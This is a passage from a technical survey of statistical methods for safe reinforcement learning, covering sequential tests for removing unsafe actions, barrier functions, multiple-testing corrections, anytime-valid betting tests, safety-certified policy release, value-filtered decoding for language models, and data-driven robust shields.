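The true error rate is usually below α because of the overshoot. In this example, the money is between 20 and 40 units when the learner removes an action, so the probability of removing an action with a 5% harm rate is between 2.5% and 5%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) calculates the gap for a test on exponentially distributed data. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 16 raises the true error rate from 4% to exactly 5% and reduces the average number of trials from 121 to 113. Fischer and Ramdas reduce the gap by raising the score slightly after each trial, as far as the error limit permits. Their test never stops later than the original one and used 3.4% to 11.8% fewer trials in simulations with normally distributed data.

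### The error that alpha limits

Here, α limits the probability of rejecting a safe action, whereas the error probability δ in Safe-LUCB limits the probability of admitting an unsafe one. Choosing α does not limit the probability that the learner uses an unsafe action, which is close to certain early on because all the unsafe actions start in the approved set. The method limits the learner's use of unsafe actions but does not prevent it.

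Engineers who lower α in the hope of making the system safer will therefore get more damage. The learner then needs stronger evidence before it removes anything, so unsafe actions stay available for longer. The table gives the average number of trials before the learner removes an action just over the harm limit of 0.1:

| Slack | α = 20% | α = 5% | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 19–38 | 36–55 | 55–74 |
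| 0.05 | 78–111 | 145–179 | 223–257 |
| 0.02 | 635–723 | 1,183–1,271 | 1,818–1,906 |

With a slack of 0.05, reducing α from 5% to 1% adds 78 trials, about eight of them damaging. Reducing the slack from 0.05 to 0.02 adds far more, multiplying the number of trials by seven or eight, because the number grows roughly with 1/ε².

Engineers need some slack if they want a fixed bound on exposure. Tests without slack eventually detect any harm rate above the limit, but the number of trials they need grows without bound as the harm rate approaches the limit. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this number must grow slightly faster than 1/kl, where kl now measures the distance between the action's true harm rate and the limit.

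Because of the slack, the test guarantees nothing for actions with harm rates between 5% and 10%, even though they are within the limit. Their chance of removal depends on whether their score rises or falls on average, and the direction changes at a harm rate of about 7.2%. An action with a harm rate of 8% is safe, but the learner will certainly remove it after using it for long enough. An action with a harm rate of 6% has up to a 21% chance of being removed.

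### Exposure with many actions

The learner keeps a separate score for each action. If M actions are unsafe, expected exposure is at most M times the bound for a single action, no matter how long the learner runs or how it chooses among the remaining actions. The test can therefore run alongside any reward-seeking algorithm.

Chen and colleagues also trim an approved set, but the expected number of unsafe rounds in their method can grow with the logarithm of the total number of rounds, T. This is because they aim to keep regret low, and a learner with a fixed 5% chance of permanently losing the best safe action would have regret that grows in proportion to T. Their learner requires stronger evidence the longer it runs, and an excluded action can return to the approved set. Castellano and colleagues get a fixed limit on exposure by accepting a fixed chance of losing good actions.

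The conservation ratio measures this loss. It is the share of actions with harm rates of at most μ − ε that remain in the approved set, and its expected value is at least 1 − α. With 100 such actions and α = 0.05, the learner loses up to five on average, so a low error rate for each action does not guarantee that all of them stay in the set.

The main simulation used 1,000 actions and a harm limit of 0.1. Each action had a random harm rate between 0 and 0.2, so about half were unsafe. The learner picked at random among the remaining actions. The results were averages over 16 runs. As the theory predicts, a larger α or a larger slack lowered exposure but also removed more safe actions.

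The 2020 paper had already run an equivalent test with a slack of 0.05. With α = 0.1, the bound is 112 trials per unsafe action. The learner removed most unsafe actions sooner and a few later, and the average stayed below the bound, as expected, because most of the unsafe actions were well over the limit. Wald's equation gives 47 to 61 trials when averaged over harm rates between 10% and 20%. Even so, 500 unsafe actions would cause 3,200 to 4,200 damaging rounds before the learner removed them all.

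The conservation ratio also leaves out some of the safe actions that the learner removes. With a slack of 0.05, it covers only the roughly 250 actions with harm rates up to 5%. Another 250 are within the limit but inside the slack, and about 140 of these have harm rates above the turning point of 7.2%. In a long enough run, the learner will remove all 140, more than a quarter of all the safe actions, without changing the ratio.

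### Learning which states are dangerous

In an MDP, some unsafe actions, such as the robot's move down from A on the six-cell floor, cause no damage themselves. A classical shield finds them using a list of possible transitions, while Castellano and colleagues' method finds them from experience.

Their barrier function B(s, a) has only two values. It is 0 if the learner can take action a in state s and then avoid damage forever with certainty, and −∞ if it cannot. The approved set in each state contains the actions with a value of 0. The learner starts with 0 everywhere. After taking action a in state s, arriving in s′ and receiving the damage signal d, it updates

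B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′)

The term log(1 − d) is 0 without damage and −∞ with damage. The last term is −∞ only if the learner has already removed every action in the new state. Either event removes the action permanently, because nothing added to −∞ can make it 0 again.

Suppose the robot doesn't know where the ice or the shaft is, and a crew can place it in any cell for each trial. It has 12 combinations of cell and move to test:

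| What happens | Moves that the robot removes |
|---|---|
| It falls into the shaft | down from C; up, left and right from E |
| It arrives in E after removing every move there | down from B; up and right from D |
| It arrives in D after removing every move there | down from A |

The remaining moves are exactly those the classical shield allows. The robot needs no model, but it falls four times. It can remove the other four unsafe moves without falling, because it has already learned that their destinations are dangerous. If it slides in 10% of trials on the ice and tests the remaining moves at random, it needs about 210 trials on average. About half of these use unsafe moves, so exposure is around 105, although the robot falls only four times.

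### A bound on detection time

The robot cannot detect that D is dangerous until it has removed every move in E. Dangerous states form layers in this way, and the lag, L, is the number of layers. On the six-cell floor, E is the first layer and D is the second, so L = 2.

Let n be the number of state-action pairs and ρ the smallest nonzero transition probability. If the learner can test any pair at any time, and picks at random among those it has not removed, the expected number of trials until it has found every unsafe pair is at most

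(L + 1) · (n/ρ) · (1 + log n)

The paper has log(n + 1) instead of 1 + log n, but log(n + 1) is slightly too small because it is less than the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The proof divides learning into L + 1 stages, one for each layer and a final one for unsafe actions in safe states. Each stage is a bandit problem under the zero-tolerance rule.

For the six-cell floor, the bound is about 1,250 trials, six times the true average. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, but their main point is that it is finite, which also makes expected exposure finite. Multiplying the bound by 1 + log(1/δ) gives a number of trials that is enough with probability 1 − δ. For 95% certainty, that number is about four times the bound.

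Finding a nearly optimal policy generally takes far more data than finding unsafe actions, because the learner has to estimate long-run rewards accurately rather than just see each dangerous transition once. The learner can also update the barrier without using rewards. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) therefore proposes adding the damage signal to reinforcement learning as a separate input, so that the barrier learner can work alongside standard algorithms such as Q-learning.

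*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* extends the idea to a hard cap on damage per episode. For each state-action pair, the learner calculates the smallest damage budget that lets it take the action and be certain of staying within the cap, rather than marking the pair as safe or unsafe. It approves the action if the remaining budget is at least that large. The calculation requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If there are 100 states and four actions, and every possible transition has a probability of at least 5%, sampling each state-action pair 286 times reveals every possible transition with 95% probability.

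### From tables to neural networks

A table with one entry per state-action pair is impractical for continuous states, such as a robot's exact position and speed. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a neural network to predict the barrier, in environments where each action has only one possible outcome.

The barrier equation has more than one solution, and one of them marks every action in every state as unsafe. This solution is consistent, because an action is unsafe if every state it leads to is unsafe, but it is useless. A table avoids it by starting at 0 and changing an entry only after damage or arrival in a state with no approved actions. A network generalises from one state to others, so a few mistaken predictions can spread. The researchers therefore include examples of states they already know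 to be safe, which helped prevent the all-unsafe solution in their tests. They prove that every other solution describes a region in which the learner can stay safe forever.

The more common remedy is a discount factor, which gives later danger less weight. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one and proves that repeated updates converge to a single solution. Castellano, Min and colleagues object that discounting makes the boundary between safe and unsafe states less accurate, and that a learner in an approximately safe region may still be unable to avoid damage. Their method outperformed a well-known discounted one in preliminary tests with a simulated pendulum, but this task is too simple to settle the question.

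### Resets, stable harm rates and a visible signal

The detection bound for MDPs assumes that the learner can test any state-action pair at any time. A simulator permits this, but a real robot testing actions at the edge of a shaft would have to drive back there for every trial. In a simulated navigation task, the researchers ran two million episodes, each from a random starting state, to learn the barrier. The system must also recover fully after each harm, so the method is unsuitable where the first serious mistake cannot be undone.

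Harm must also be repeatable, meaning that an action's harm rate stays the same. Suppose a valve setting causes no damage for 1,000 rounds, and then a worn part raises its harm rate to 50%. With the test settings used above, its score will have fallen to −54 by the time the harm rate rises. The learner then needs about 180 more rounds, about 90 of them damaging, to remove it. If the harm rate had been 50% from the start, removal would have taken 9 to 12 rounds. Resetting the score to zero whenever it turned negative would speed up detection, but the limit on false rejections would no longer hold, because any action that sometimes causes damage would eventually, by chance, cause enough in a short period to be removed.

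Finally, the learner must detect damage and know which action caused it. If a sensor misses half of all damage, an action with a harm rate of 10% produces the same data as one with a rate of 5%, and the test keeps it with a probability of at least 95%. The zero-tolerance rule is less affected, since missing half the damage only doubles its expected exposure, but a single false alarm permanently removes a safe action. If false alarms keep occurring at random, the learner will eventually have no actions left.

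## Error rates over many actions and repeated tests

The one-sided ratio test of Castellano and colleagues can remove an action but cannot certify one as safe. Engineers who want evidence that an action is safe before the learner uses it freely need a different test. They also need to know what that test's error rate means when they apply it to many actions repeatedly.

### What the 5% refers to

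Calling a valve setting "95% safe" can confuse the harm limit (say, 1% per round) with the error level, which is the probability that the test gives a wrong answer (say, 5%).

A test's error level limits only the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the test keeps unless the data contradict it. In the ratio test, the null hypothesis was "this action is safe", so the 5% level limited the probability of rejecting a safe action. To limit the probability of admitting an unsafe action, the null hypothesis must be "this action is unsafe".

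| Null hypothesis | Status of an action with no data | What a 5% error level limits |
|---|---|---|
| The action is safe | approved | removal of a safe action |
| The action is unsafe | not approved | approval of an unsafe action |

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) uses the second kind of null. The method adjusts a trained prediction model, for example by choosing the threshold above which it reports a tumour. For each candidate threshold, the null is that its risk exceeds the limit, and rejecting the null approves the threshold.

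### Certifying one hundred actions

The simplest test of this kind approves an action only after n trials without damage. For the valve, a harm limit of 1% required 299 trials, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 5%.

Suppose the engineers run this test on 100 actions, each with a harm rate of exactly 1%. On average, the test wrongly approves five of them, and the probability that it approves at least one is over 99%.

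The Bonferroni correction divides the error level by the number of tests. Each action is then tested at a level of 0.05% and needs 757 trials without damage to be approved. The probability of approving at least one unsafe action is at most 5%, even if the results for different actions are correlated. A shield built from estimated transition probabilities needs the same correction, since a single wrong confidence interval can invalidate its guarantee.

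| Number of actions | Trials per action, harm limit 1% | Trials per action, harm limit 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 100 | 757 | 7,598 |
| 10,000 | 1,215 | 12,200 |

The number of trials per action grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, so testing a hundred times as many actions adds 458 trials per action at the 1% limit. A limit ten times as strict needs ten times as many trials. For engineers with a fixed budget, the harm limit therefore matters more than the number of actions, although the total can still be large. Testing 100 actions at 757 trials each takes 75,700 trials.

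The correction also makes safe actions more likely to fail the test. An action with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of passing the 299-trial test and a 47% chance of passing the 757-trial test.

The formula behind the test can matter more than either number. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable as the observed one if the null is true. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) presents the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues with a simple p-value based on Hoeffding's inequality, exp(−2n(limit − observed rate)²). With a 1% limit and no damage, this p-value takes 14,979 trials to fall to 5%. The sharper formula that Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend reduces to 0.99ⁿ in the same case, so its p-value falls to 5% after 299 trials.

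If engineers know enough about the actions to order them in advance, they can replace the correction with fixed-sequence testing. They test each action in order at the full 5% level and stop at the first failure. A false admission can happen only if the first unsafe action in the sequence passes, which has a probability of at most 5%. For the ten valve settings, going from narrow to wide, each test takes 299 trials instead of the 528 that Bonferroni requires. Testing in sequence also damages the plant only about once, because setting 7 usually fails and the engineers then never try settings 8 to 10. Testing all ten would damage it about four times. However, if a safe setting fails its test by chance, every setting after it is blocked. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also allow several starting points, with the error level divided among them.

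### Any mistake, or a share of mistakes

The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false admission among all the actions tested. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false admissions in the approved set:

FDR = E[false admissions / max(approved actions, 1)]

Suppose 10 of the 100 actions never cause damage and the other 90 each have a harm rate of exactly 1%. On average, the uncorrected 299-trial test approves all ten safe actions and four or five unsafe ones, so about 30% of the approved set is unsafe. A 5% error level per test therefore does not determine the share of approved actions that are unsafe, which also depends on how many of the candidates were unsafe.

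One way to control this share uses e-values. An e-value is a score that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null is true, so a high score is evidence against the null. For the clean-record test, the score starts at 1, grows by a factor of 1/0.99 with each harmless trial and drops to 0 at the first damage. The eBH procedure, which Wang and Ramdas published in 2022, approves the k actions with the highest scores, where k is the largest number for which all of them score at least

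(number of actions) / (k × error level)

With 100 actions and a level of 5%, approving one action requires a score of 2,000, or 757 clean trials. Approving ten requires 528 clean trials per action, and approving all 100 requires 299 per action. The guarantee holds even if the scores depend on each other.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, used language models to search other generative models for patterns of behaviour, such as a tendency to write overlong summaries. Without such a correction, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. Adding eBH lowered the rate to about the 10% target, but the searches found 36% fewer true patterns on average with the same number of queries.

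Family-wise error is the safer measure for a learner that chooses freely from the approved set. If the set contains no unsafe actions, any choice the learner makes is safe. A false discovery rate of 5% describes the set as a whole, but a reward-seeking learner doesn't choose all its actions equally often. In the valve plant, the widest settings give the most reward and are also the most dangerous, so the learner would tend to settle on the actions that were approved by mistake. The false discovery rate suits an early screening step, where engineers check each candidate again before anyone uses it.

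### Checking the data more than once

The 299-trial test also assumes that the engineers decide on 299 trials beforehand. If a setting causes damage once, they might extend the test rather than give up. A test that tolerates one damaging trial needs 473 trials for the same 5% level, and tests that tolerate two or three need more. The table shows what happens to an action with a harm rate of exactly 1% if the engineers apply each test in turn to the growing record.

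| Trials so far | Damaging rounds tolerated | Chance of passing this test alone | Chance of having passed by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| 773 | 3 | 5.0% | 10.7% |

Each look at the results gives the unsafe action another chance to pass by luck. Restarting the test from zero is worse, because the action has a 22% chance of passing at least once in five separate attempts at the 299-trial test.

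Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, found the same problem in simulated comparisons of robot policies. When they reran a standard fixed-sample test as each result came in, it exceeded its 5% error limit. Three tests designed for sequential use stayed within theirs.

An anytime-valid test keeps its error level however often anyone looks at the data. Betting provides a general way to build one. The ratio test was a bet against an action being safe. To certify an action, an imaginary gambler bets against its being unsafe. Taga, Oymak and Shekhar (2026), in *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing*, give the gambler's wealth after each trial as

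Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ · (1 + λₙ(Xₙ − m))

Here X is 1 for damage and 0 otherwise, m is the harm limit, and λ is the stake, which is negative for a bet on little damage. The gambler may change the stake but must set it before seeing the next result. If the action is unsafe, such bets are fair at best, so Ville's inequality again gives the gambler at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting wealth. The engineers approve the action when the wealth reaches that level. For 100 actions, they would wait for 2,000 times the starting wealth.

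With the highest possible stake, this is the same as the 299-trial test, and the first damaging trial bankrupts the gambler. With λ = −0.5, each harmless trial multiplies the wealth by 1.005 and each damaging one by 0.505. An action that does no damage then passes after 601 trials, but each damaging trial only sets an action back by 137 trials. An action with a harm rate of 0.1% is certain to pass eventually, after about 700 trials on average.

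The confidence sets of Safe-LUCB likewise hold for all rounds at once. This kind of protection reduces statistical power when the number of trials is limited anyway. Snyder and colleagues compared a test that is valid for any number of trials with their own method, STEP, which is valid up to a maximum the user sets in advance. For large differences in success rate, the two needed about the same number of trials. In a harder comparison across several simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials and the unlimited test 554. Neither test was conclusive for two real robot policies that succeeded in 68 and 76 of 100 trials. Taga and colleagues keep the betting test but adapt the stakes to a deadline. Their analysis suggests betting more aggressively when far behind schedule and more cautiously when well ahead.

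In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) apply such bets to a language model in use. In their example, a hospital's model answers clinical questions, and an automatic check flags faulty answers. At most 5% of the answers released may be faulty. The system releases an answer if the model's confidence meets a threshold, which the system has to learn. It runs one bet for each of 15 candidate thresholds and divides the error level among them. Each bet's null hypothesis is that its threshold is unsafe, and the system uses the most permissive threshold certified so far. Because the check runs before release, the system can gather evidence about a threshold without exposing anyone to the answers it would let through, which is not possible with a valve.

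With high probability, the share of faulty answers then stays below 5% plus a margin at every round. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of answers released, so the bound is loosest at the start, when the hospital in the example is worried about a cluster of failures. The proof assumes that faults become more common as confidence falls and that the model does not drift too far. In tests on eight benchmarks, the method was the only one of ten that kept to its limit and still released answers in every setting.

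### Testing a whole policy before release

Tests of single actions can miss delayed harm in an MDP, so engineers can instead treat a complete policy as one action and an episode as one trial. By the earlier calculation, 299 episodes without harm are enough to certify that a policy's chance of harm per episode is below 1%. This test covers the finished policy but does not restrict what the learner does during training.

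A new policy can sometimes be tested without new trials, by reweighting the records of the current policy. High-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, adopts a new policy only if such a test gives strong evidence that it beats the current one. Suppose the plant has chosen setting 6 in 90% of rounds and setting 8 in 10%, and the new policy would choose each half the time. Every recorded round at setting 8 then counts five times. If 5 of 1,000 recorded rounds caused damage, all at setting 8, the estimated damage rate for the new policy is 5 × 5 / 1,000, or 2.5%. This estimate is much less certain than one based on 1,000 rounds at setting 8, because only 100 of the recorded rounds used that setting. The records also can't be used to estimate the damage rate of a policy that uses setting 9, which the old policy never tried.

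*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) describes two versions of the 2015 method. One uses confidence intervals that hold for any sample size, and the other uses a t-test. The paper's own method splits the data in two, choosing a policy with one part and testing it against the baseline with the other. Separate test data is needed because the policy that scores best among many candidates has usually benefited from luck, and testing it on the same data would count that luck as evidence.

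Seldonian algorithms apply this scheme to any measurable kind of harm. The user supplies a harm measure and an error level δ, and the algorithm may return an unsafe policy with probability at most δ. If the test fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". According to *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), the original 2019 version managed diabetes in a simulation and avoided policies that led to dangerously low blood sugar.

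Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, extend the approach to language models. They train a model to be helpful while keeping its average harm score below a limit by a margin, so that it is likely to pass a later safety test. For the test, they use held-out prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's average harm score, and they release the model only if the bound is within the limit.

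With δ = 10%, none of 30 training runs produced an unsafe model. Thirty successes rule out failure rates above 9.5% with 95% confidence, so the experiment is only just large enough to support the 10% guarantee. The runs also drew on resampled data, so they were not fully independent. The guarantee limits the average score from a trained cost model, not the worst answer, and it assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

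Angelopoulos and colleagues test every candidate and correct for multiple testing, so the user can pick any approved one afterwards. *SNPL* (2025) combines the two approaches. It reduces a large class of policies to a smaller set, in a way that depends only weakly on any single data point, then calculates joint bounds for that set from the same data. If no policy passes, it returns the baseline. Its safety theorem is asymptotic, so it holds exactly only in the limit of infinite data.

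Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, adjust the new policy until it passes. They cap how much more often it may choose an action than a trusted policy does. Suppose the trusted policy chooses setting 8 in 1% of rounds and the new one would choose it in 60%. A cap of 10 times the trusted policy's rate cuts this to 10%, or 20% after the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, and the chance of damage falls from 3% to 1%. The method starts with a cap so low that the new policy is almost identical to the trusted one. It raises the cap as long as the damage rate estimated from the trusted policy's reweighted data, plus a margin, stays within the limit.

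This bounds average harm, which is a weaker guarantee. For example, a procedure that returns a harmless policy half the time and a policy with a 2% harm rate the other half meets an average limit of 1%, even though half of its policies exceed that limit. The weaker guarantee is also less restrictive. In a medical question-answering test, a related method of theirs retained at least as many true claims as Learn then Test, and often many more. In a simulated sequence-design task, over 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals were unusable, and moderate limits slightly improved the final result because the learner wasted fewer trials. Calculating the weights exactly is impractical, so the experiments used approximations that the proof does not cover.

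| Method | What it bounds | Source of test data |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence policy improvement | probability of adopting a policy worse than the baseline | records of an earlier policy |
| Chittepu and colleagues | probability of releasing a model with too high an average harm score | held-out prompts |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues | probability that any approved setting exceeds the risk limit | a separate random sample |
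| *SNPL* | probability of returning a policy that breaks any requirement, for large samples | the records used to choose the policy |
| Prinster and colleagues | average harm | data from the trusted policy and its successors |
| Khosravi and Huo | share of faulty answers released, at every round | the system's own answers in use |

Two methods from autumn 2026 use similar guarantees. *CORE-RL* (2026) tests finished policies without access to their internal workings and applies the Bonferroni correction across the environment configurations it runs them in. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which is for learners that train only on recorded data, measured how often its method issued a false certificate by drawing 2,000 calibration samples per task and random seed. The worst rates for three variants were 4.4%, 6.1% and 5.4%, all below the limit of 10%.

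Some certificates concern only reward. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes certificates that bound, after every episode, how far the current policy falls short of the best one. It recommends requiring them before deployment in safety-sensitive settings, but a policy with near-optimal reward can still do harm if the reward doesn't account for that harm.

### Knockoffs: screening for relevance

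Controlling an error rate helps with safety only if the null hypothesis is about safety. *Where to Intervene* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) instead tests whether each part of an action has any effect, and limits the false discovery rate of those tests. In robot control, each action is a list of numbers, such as the forces at different joints. The null hypothesis is that a given number affects neither the reward nor the next state.

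Whenever the policy chooses an action, the program draws a second one, called the knockoff, from the same policy in the same state but never carries it out. A statistical model then scores how well each number in both actions predicts what happened. A number that matters should score higher than its knockoff, while a useless one is equally likely to score higher or lower. The count of numbers that score well below their knockoffs therefore estimates how many useless ones score well above theirs by chance, and the program uses this estimate to set its selection threshold. Because successive steps of an episode are related, the program splits the data into subsets of widely spaced steps, repeats the selection on each, and combines the results by vote.

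The theorem limits a modified false discovery rate for the selection on each sample, before the vote. At the 10% level used, the modified rate adds 10 to the denominator, which makes it lenient for short lists. For example, if one of four selected numbers is useless, the rate is 1/14 (about 7%) instead of 1/4 (25%).

The method did better in simulations than this suggests. Zhang and Cai added 20 or 50 useless numbers to three robot tasks and ran the selection on the first 4,000 steps. It kept every useful number and almost no useless ones. With 50 added, one algorithm's final reward in a task where a four-legged robot walks was 572 with selection and 152 without it. In a simulation of sepsis treatment based on hospital records, the method selected blood-pressure drugs and intravenous fluids, but not beta blockers or diuretics.

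That last result shows why the method does not screen for safety. Beta blockers and diuretics may well affect the patient, but they had no direct effect on the organ-failure score used as the outcome. A powerful drug whose maximum dose is lethal would pass easily because it is relevant. The method also leaves the action space unchanged and only masks the rejected numbers in the networks that learn.

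### Filtering text with few needless interventions

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) test for safety in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, but with "safe" as the null hypothesis. Their method works like a shield for a language model, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A small network estimates V, the probability that the finished response will be safe given the text so far. If a token would take V below a threshold c, the filter rejects it and the model draws another.

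The bounded error is a needless intervention, a change to a response that would have been safe anyway. Suppose the model answers every prompt safely with probability p. If V is exact, the share of safe responses that the filter changes is at most

c / (1 − c) · (1 − p) / p

With p = 90%, this bound is 4.8% for a threshold of 0.3 and 11.1% for 0.5. The proof again uses a betting argument. Among responses that end up safe, the odds of an unsafe ending, divided by the odds at the start, behave like the wealth of a gambler making fair bets. The odds start at 1 to 9. For V to fall below 0.3, they must rise above 7 to 3, which is 21 times the starting odds, and a gambler making fair bets has at most a 1/21 chance of multiplying their wealth by 21.

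This argument doesn't hold when V is estimated, so the researchers set the threshold using held-out safe responses instead. In their tests, the rate of needless interventions stayed close to the chosen level.

On three datasets, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5% and from 86% to 92.5%. A competing method reached 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%. To get the filter's results, the researchers set the permitted rate of needless interventions to 45%, 85% and 65%. The bound holds, but at these levels it allows the filter to change a large share of safe responses. The method does not limit how many unsafe responses get through. If every token in a batch fails the test, the filter uses the best of them. The same language model supplied the safety labels for training and judged the results.

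### When error probabilities multiply

Some systems need several uncertain judgements to be right at once. In *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts*, Baumann and Schön (2024) used SafeOpt to tune a controller that balances a pole on a rotating arm. Before each experiment, someone might attach one of two weights to the pole, and a controller that is safe with one weight may drop the pole with another. The learner has only a camera image from which to identify which weight, if any, is attached.

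A classifier estimates from the image which weight is present and how uncertain that estimate is. If even the cautious estimate of its probability exceeds a threshold, the learner proceeds. Otherwise it runs a separate identification experiment with a controller known to be safe for every weight, and compares the pole's movement with earlier recordings. Those identifications also provide the training data for the classifier. For an experiment to be safe, four things have to go right, and the guarantee is their product:

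(1 − δ_safe) · p_safe · (1 − δ_class) · (1 − δ_MMD)

The first factor comes from SafeOpt, the second is the classifier's threshold, the third covers the classifier's uncertainty bounds, and the fourth covers the identification experiments. With the threshold of 0.8 used in the simulation and a 5% probability for each of the other errors, the product is only 69%. Subtracting the sum of the four error probabilities from 1 gives a similar figure, 65%, and does not require the errors to be independent. For an overall guarantee of 95%, each of the four error probabilities could be only slightly above 1%.

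Failures were much rarer than the bound allows. The pole never dropped in the hardware experiments, which produced 312 images. In 1,000 simulated rounds there were no failures, although a 69% guarantee would allow 314 on average. SafeOpt without information about the weight failed 55 times. Identifying the weight before every experiment also prevented all failures but doubled the experimentation time. The classifier saved part of that added time once it had enough data.

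## Shields built from data

A shield that limits the probability of harm needs transition probabilities, which engineers usually have to estimate from trials. Treating the observed frequencies as exact can be dangerous. Suppose the robot on the six-cell floor slides in 10% of its moves on the ice, but the engineers don't know the rate. If they test the move up from E 20 times, there is a 12% chance that the robot never slides. A shield built from 20 trials without a slide would treat E, the cell next to the shaft, as perfectly safe.

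An interval MDP gives each transition probability as a range instead of a single number. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build one from a fixed set of records. They make the ranges wide enough to contain all the true probabilities at once, at a chosen confidence level such as 90%. They then compute the shield for the most dangerous probabilities within the ranges.

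### Learning the model and the shield together

Fixed records help only if someone has already collected them, and collecting them can itself cause harm. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gather the data while the learner is running. The engineers must know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The method repeats five steps:

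1. Count how often each action in each state has led to each possible next state.
2. Turn the counts into a range for every transition probability.
3. Calculate the worst-case risk of every action.
4. Allow the actions whose worst-case risk is within the limit.
5. Let the learner run for a number of episodes under this shield, then start again.

For step 2, Hoeffding's inequality gives a range that extends a distance η on either side of the observed frequency:

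η = √( log(2/δ_T) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of times the learner has taken the action in that state. The total error probability δ covers the whole model, so each unknown transition gets an equal share δ_T, as in a Bonferroni correction.

Step 3 uses the same recursion as a shield with a known model, but picks the most harmful probabilities in the ranges:

r(s, a) = max over P in the ranges of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

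V(s′) is the lowest worst-case risk available in the next state, with one fewer step of lookahead. The maximum puts as much probability on the most dangerous next states as the ranges allow.

Three moves on the six-cell floor have uncertain outcomes: up from D, and up and left from E. Each has two possible results, so there are six unknown probabilities. With δ = 10% and an observed slide rate of 10%, the ranges narrow as follows:

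| Trials of each move | Range for the chance of a slide | Worst-case risk of moving down from A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0 to 100% | 100% |
| 100 | almost 0 to 25.5% | 6.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% to 14.9% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 8.5% to 11.5% | 1.3% |

The true risk is 1%. Under a limit of 5%, the shield blocks the move after 100 trials and allows it after 1,000.

When no action meets the limit, the shield allows every action whose worst-case risk is within a small margin (one percentage point by default) of the lowest. Like a delta-shield, it uses only the current state, so permitted risks can add up to more than the limit over an episode.

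### How a cautious shield starves itself of data

Suppose the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows it. The robust shield is like growing an approved set, and the optimistic shield is like trimming one.

A robust shield can block the trials that would show a rejected move to be safe. On the six-cell floor, after 100 trials of each uncertain move, about 57 more of each would bring the worst-case risk of moving down from A below 5%. But a robot that starts in the top row can reach the ice only by moving down, and the shield blocks every such move. The robot gathers no more data about the ice, so the ranges don't change and a wrongly rejected move stays blocked. As Brorholt and colleagues note, the shield doesn't distinguish an action that the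 data show to be risky from one with too little data to judge.

Their remedy is to have the learner pick at random from all actions, including blocked ones, in 5% of steps. This keeps data coming in, but the shield's limit does not hold during training. In cell C, for example, half of the random moves would send the robot down the shaft, so each step it spends there would carry a 2.5% chance of a fall.

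When the researchers restricted the random steps to allowed actions, the learner stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route. This kept it from finding better routes in two tasks, but made no difference to reward in some others because the first route was good enough.

### What the adaptive shield achieved

Brorholt and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks with 202 to 2,000 states, running each configuration 100 times with a risk limit of 5%. In most tasks, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities.

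The benefit was greatest in tasks where unsafe behavior brought higher rewards. In the crossroads task, the learner chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which it may slip into an unsafe state. Without a shield, the final policy earned a reward of 9.57 and was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. With the adaptive shield, the learner took the safe road and earned 5.12. In the gravity task, a spacecraft-like agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well. The unshielded policy earned 30.35 but crashed in 99.2% of episodes. The adaptive shield cut the crash rate to 3.9%, with a reward of 8.27. A shield with the true probabilities allowed a reward of 19.86 at a similar risk (4.5%), so uncertainty about the model reduced the reward by more than half.

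How the program turns counts into a model also mattered. The researchers compared Hoeffding ranges with two alternatives. One, MAP, adds nine imaginary observations of every possible outcome, then makes a single estimate of each probability. This makes rare accidents look common at first, which is probably why the learner hardly left its starting area in a task where an ant has to walk around a predator.

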